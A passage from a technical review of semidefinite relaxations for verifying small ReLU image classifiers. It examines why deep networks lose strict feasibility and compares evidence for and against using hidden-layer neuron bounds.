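
Eliminating the neuron removes the problem at its source. For an input $x$ in $[1,3]$, only the rows for $1$ and $x$ remain, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

is feasible and positive definite, since the interval allows a second moment of up to 5 at mean 2. Specialists call this kind of step facial reduction. In general it requires solving further semidefinite programs to find out which directions to remove, but for a fixed-sign neuron the neuron bounds already identify the direction.

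The weaker equation $Y[z]=Y[x]$ allows a positive definite matrix because it lets $z-x$ keep some variance. That variance loosened the bound in the example with $p+q=4$.

### Failure in deep networks

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, reports a failure that occurs even without squared equations. They define interior-point vanishing as the lifted program's tendency to lose its positive definite solutions as the network gets deeper. Their program has the three ReLU conditions and an interval on every input and hidden output. α-CROWN computes the intervals, and a preprocessing step deletes the neurons that these intervals show to be inactive.

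To measure how much room the constraints leave, they computed the largest $\lambda$ for which some feasible matrix has all its eigenvalues at or above $\lambda$. The program is strictly feasible exactly when $\lambda>0$. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), shrunk to $5\times5$ pixels. For each dataset and depth, they paired ten images with five networks, which gave 50 instances. The solver used 512-bit arithmetic, far more precise than the usual 64 bits.

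| Layers | Solved, digits | Average $\lambda$, digits | Solved, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 100% |
| 6 | 98% | $8.1\times10^{-8}$ | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | 94% |
| 10 | 18% | $-4.1\times10^{-10}$ | 26% |
| 12 | 2% | $-8.3\times10^{-10}$ | 4% |
| 16 | 0% | $-1.2\times10^{-9}$ | 0% |

The negative values must be solver errors, because any actual run of the network gives a feasible matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the true $\lambda$ is at least zero. Up to eight layers, $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two layers added. If this decline continued, $\lambda$ would be about $10^{-10}$ at ten layers, which is smaller than the errors in the table. The data therefore fit a steady decline at least as well as a complete loss of strict feasibility.

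Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier verification papers, using one instance per network and ordinary precision, and conclude that all four show the same failure. This evidence is weaker. Two of the networks had $\lambda$ of $1.1\times10^{-4}$ and $5.3\times10^{-5}$, larger than the values for the two-layer networks in the table, which caused hardly any trouble. The other two had negative values, with magnitudes up to $1.8\times10^{-4}$, so the errors were as large as the quantity being measured.

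### Why depth might matter

The first of the paper's two reasons for the failure is inactive neurons. If a neuron's upper limit is zero, its interval constraint forces $Y[z^2]=0$, which makes the matrix singular. Preprocessing removes these neurons, but no practical method finds every inactive neuron, and Ueda and colleagues argue that a single missed one can cause the failure. However, a missed neuron still has a positive computed upper limit, so the program doesn't force its output to zero. For example, the neuron with pre-activation $z_1+z_2-2.5$ from the previous section is always inactive, but with the propagated interval the lifted program still allows it a positive output.

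The second reason is small weights. Let $\tilde w$ contain a neuron's weights and bias. Ueda and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ is at most $(1+T)\|\tilde w\|^2$, where $T\ge0$ bounds the sum of squares of the previous layer's outputs. A neuron with tiny weights can therefore keep $\lambda$ small. But the theorem guarantees a $\lambda$ as low as $3.5\times10^{-9}$ only if some neuron has $\|\tilde w\|$ below $0.00006$, so it cannot explain the decline in a network with weights of ordinary size.

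In fact, a program with bounds on the input only is strictly feasible at every depth, provided that the input intervals have positive width and each neuron has a nonzero weight. The proof builds the lifted matrix one neuron at a time. Start with uncorrelated inputs that have a small positive variance. For each neuron, let the pre-activation $x$ have mean $a$ and second moment $X$, and set

$$z=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12\sqrt X\,(\cos\theta+\nu\sin\theta),$$

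where $\nu$ has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with everything before it. This choice satisfies $Y[z^2]=Y[xz]$. Since $x$ has positive variance, $\sqrt X>|a|$, so for small $\theta$ the mean of $z$ is strictly above both $0$ and $a$. The new term $\nu$ ensures that $z$ isn't a linear combination of earlier variables, so the finished matrix is positive definite.

A similar argument, starting from averages of actual runs, also covers valid intervals on hidden neurons, provided that the verifier has removed the neurons with upper limit zero and no remaining pre-activation is constant. So in an ordinary network, depth makes the interior very thin but does not eliminate it. For a solver with limited precision, a very thin interior can have the same practical effect as no interior.

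Narrow intervals contribute to this thinness. An interval of width $w$ limits a variable's variance to $w^2/4$, so $\lambda\le w^2/4$. With pixel changes of up to $2/255$, the input intervals alone limit $\lambda$ to at most $0.00006$, before the verifier adds any bounds on hidden layers. Dropping the hidden bounds helped only moderately in Ueda and colleagues' measurements. It raised the average $\lambda$ to $1.6\times10^{-8}$ at eight layers, but at twelve the average was again indistinguishable from zero.

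### Five remedies

In the second experiment, Ueda and colleagues trained 35 networks, again with 20 neurons per layer, on full-size digit images and used a solver with ordinary precision. They counted an instance as solved if the values of the lifted program and the multiplier program differed by less than $10^{-6}$. The table shows the share solved at each depth. With six or fewer layers, every method solved at least 98 percent of instances.

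| Method | Change to the program | 8 layers | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted relaxation | none | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer-based relaxation | triangle cuts, smaller matrices | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-SDP | ReLU equation may be off by 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| LeakySDP | small negative outputs allowed | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| B-Remove | bounds on the input only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
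| D-Scale | variables divided by their upper limits | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | weights rescaled layer by layer | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

B-Remove, the variant that keeps only the input bounds, did best by far. The lifted relaxation failed on 144 of the 350 instances, and B-Remove alone solved 127 of those. This is the abstract's main result, that the new methods solve 88 percent of the problems that existing methods could not.

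Strict feasibility alone does not easily explain B-Remove's success. B-Remove solved every instance at twelve layers, although in the first experiment $\lambda$ was already too small to measure at that depth. The two experiments used different image sizes and solvers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hidden bounds also hinder the solver in some other way.

The two scaling methods barely helped. D-Scale divides each variable by its upper limit, which turns the interval $[9.9,10]$ into $[0.99,1]$ and leaves it narrow. Centring each variable and dividing by half the width of its interval would turn every interval into $[-1,1]$. Dathathri and colleagues scale their variables this way in their solver, but Ueda and colleagues did not test this method.

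### Solvability and certified values

Ueda and colleagues conclude that hidden bounds are "not only unbeneficial but also even harmful". Their experiments support the claim of harm for deep networks and an interior-point solver. Their evidence that the bounds are unbeneficial is a comparison of optimal values, in which B-Remove caused no major loss relative to the layer-based relaxation.

That comparison includes only instances that every method solved. The layer-based relaxation solved one of the 50 instances at ten layers and none beyond, so nearly all the evidence comes from networks with at most eight layers. The comparison also averages differences in the objective rather than counting certified images. For the deeper networks, B-Remove solved instances that the layer-based relaxation could not, but nobody knows how tight the resulting bounds are.

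The paper also argues that the semidefinite program doesn't need hidden bounds, because the ReLU conditions are complete without them. The program's bound is still valid without them, but it can be looser. In the worked example with $|x|$, removing the hidden intervals raises the optimal bound from $0.5$ to $0.809$, and a better solver can't lower it.

### The case for hidden bounds

Chiu and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2026 paper on affine images, arguing that semidefinite relaxations need tight intermediate bounds to remain effective in deep networks. They cite Raghunathan and colleagues, Dathathri and colleagues, and their own *SDP-CROWN*.

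The first two papers support different parts of this claim. Raghunathan and colleagues found that their program certified almost nothing without bounds on the hidden layers, but that simple interval propagation gave bounds good enough for useful certificates. Their result shows that the bounds matter, but it doesn't show that they must be tight.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the effect of tighter bounds on the adversarially trained network that Raghunathan and colleagues had used. They kept the solver and constraints fixed and replaced the bounds from interval propagation with CROWN bounds. The certified share of images rose from 83.0 to 91.2 percent, while an attack failed on 93.4 percent. Switching from the earlier interior-point solver made little difference, since that program had certified 82 percent with propagated intervals. The layer-based relaxation had also reached 91 percent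 on this network, with triangle cuts and better neuron bounds. Dathathri and colleagues matched it without triangle cuts, so much of its gain may have come from the bounds.

*SDP-CROWN* is weaker evidence because it puts its ball constraints into a linear verifier, which relies on neuron bounds in a way that a full semidefinite program does not.

### How both results can hold

Depth is the most obvious difference. The network on which hidden bounds helped so much has three hidden layers, and Ueda and colleagues' solver worked well with the bounds at that depth. Failures became common at ten layers. So hidden bounds can tighten the optimum at every depth and still prevent a particular solver from finding it in a deep network.

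The size of the layers and of the allowed pixel changes may also matter. Raghunathan and colleagues used hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and allowed pixel changes of up to $0.1$, while Ueda and colleagues used layers of 20 neurons and do not state how large a change they allowed. If it was small, most neurons would have had narrow intervals and small errors, and removing the bounds would have made little difference.

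Bound quality does not easily explain the disagreement. Ueda and colleagues used α-CROWN intervals, which are usually tighter than propagated ones, so removing them should have reduced accuracy more, not less. But tighter intervals also shrink the feasible region, so they can make the program both more accurate and harder to solve.

The two groups measured success differently. Raghunathan and colleagues used the commercial solver MOSEK and counted certified images. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK because its settings permit small violations, and they saw equations violated by about $10^{-6}$. They required near-optimality, which verification doesn't require, because a bound of $-0.5$ proves that an image is safe even if the optimum is $-0.6$. The layer-based programs certified between 18 and 47 percent of images on networks with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, so programs for networks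 of roughly this depth can give useful results with hidden bounds.

A direct test would run the same wide, deep networks with and without hidden bounds and count the certified images.

### Valid bounds from unfinished runs

A verifier can also use the repair from the previous section, which does not require the solver to converge. The verifier computes the eigenvalue by which the multipliers violate the matrix inequality, and the neuron bounds limit how much the correction loosens the certified bound. If the multipliers have the right signs, this works for the output of any solver, including an interior-point run that failed the $10^{-6}$ test. A possible compromise, which neither side has tried, is to solve the program with input bounds only and then use the hidden bounds for the repair.

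Dathathri and colleagues use a first-order solver, which needs only gradients, and build the repair into its objective, so it can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Each step needs a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, mostly to estimate the eigenvalue. In one of their tests, that estimate took 200 iterations, each with at least one forward and one backward pass. An interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations.

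The guarantee depends on an accurate eigenvalue. During the run, the solver estimates it with the Lanczos method, which takes a fraction of a second but may underestimate the violation. For the final certificate, Dathathri and colleagues compute all the eigenvalues with a standard non-iterative routine, which takes about five minutes on their convolutional networks. On one of these networks, the estimated and exact bounds differed by $0.14$ on average, while the average distance between the certified bound and the best attack was $0.60$. Skipping the final computation could therefore have produced false certificates.

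On the small network where the comparison was possible, stopping early loosened the bound only slightly. Over ten images, the first-order bound was on average $0.10$ looser than the interior-point optimum, and that optimum was $0.80$ away from the best attack. Most of the remaining gap was due to the relaxation.

It is unknown whether this holds at ten or more layers. Ueda and colleagues expect a thin interior to hamper first-order solvers even more, but they did not test any, because such solvers cannot establish whether an interior exists. Dathathri and colleagues' image classifiers have at most three hidden layers. On the larger of their two convolutional architectures, with about 20,000 activations, the solver certified 32.8 percent of images after ordinary adversarial training, while 64.0 percent survived an attack. An interior-point solver cannot handle a network of this size, so the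 optimum is not available for comparison, and the gap between the two figures could come from the relaxation, unfinished optimisation or both.
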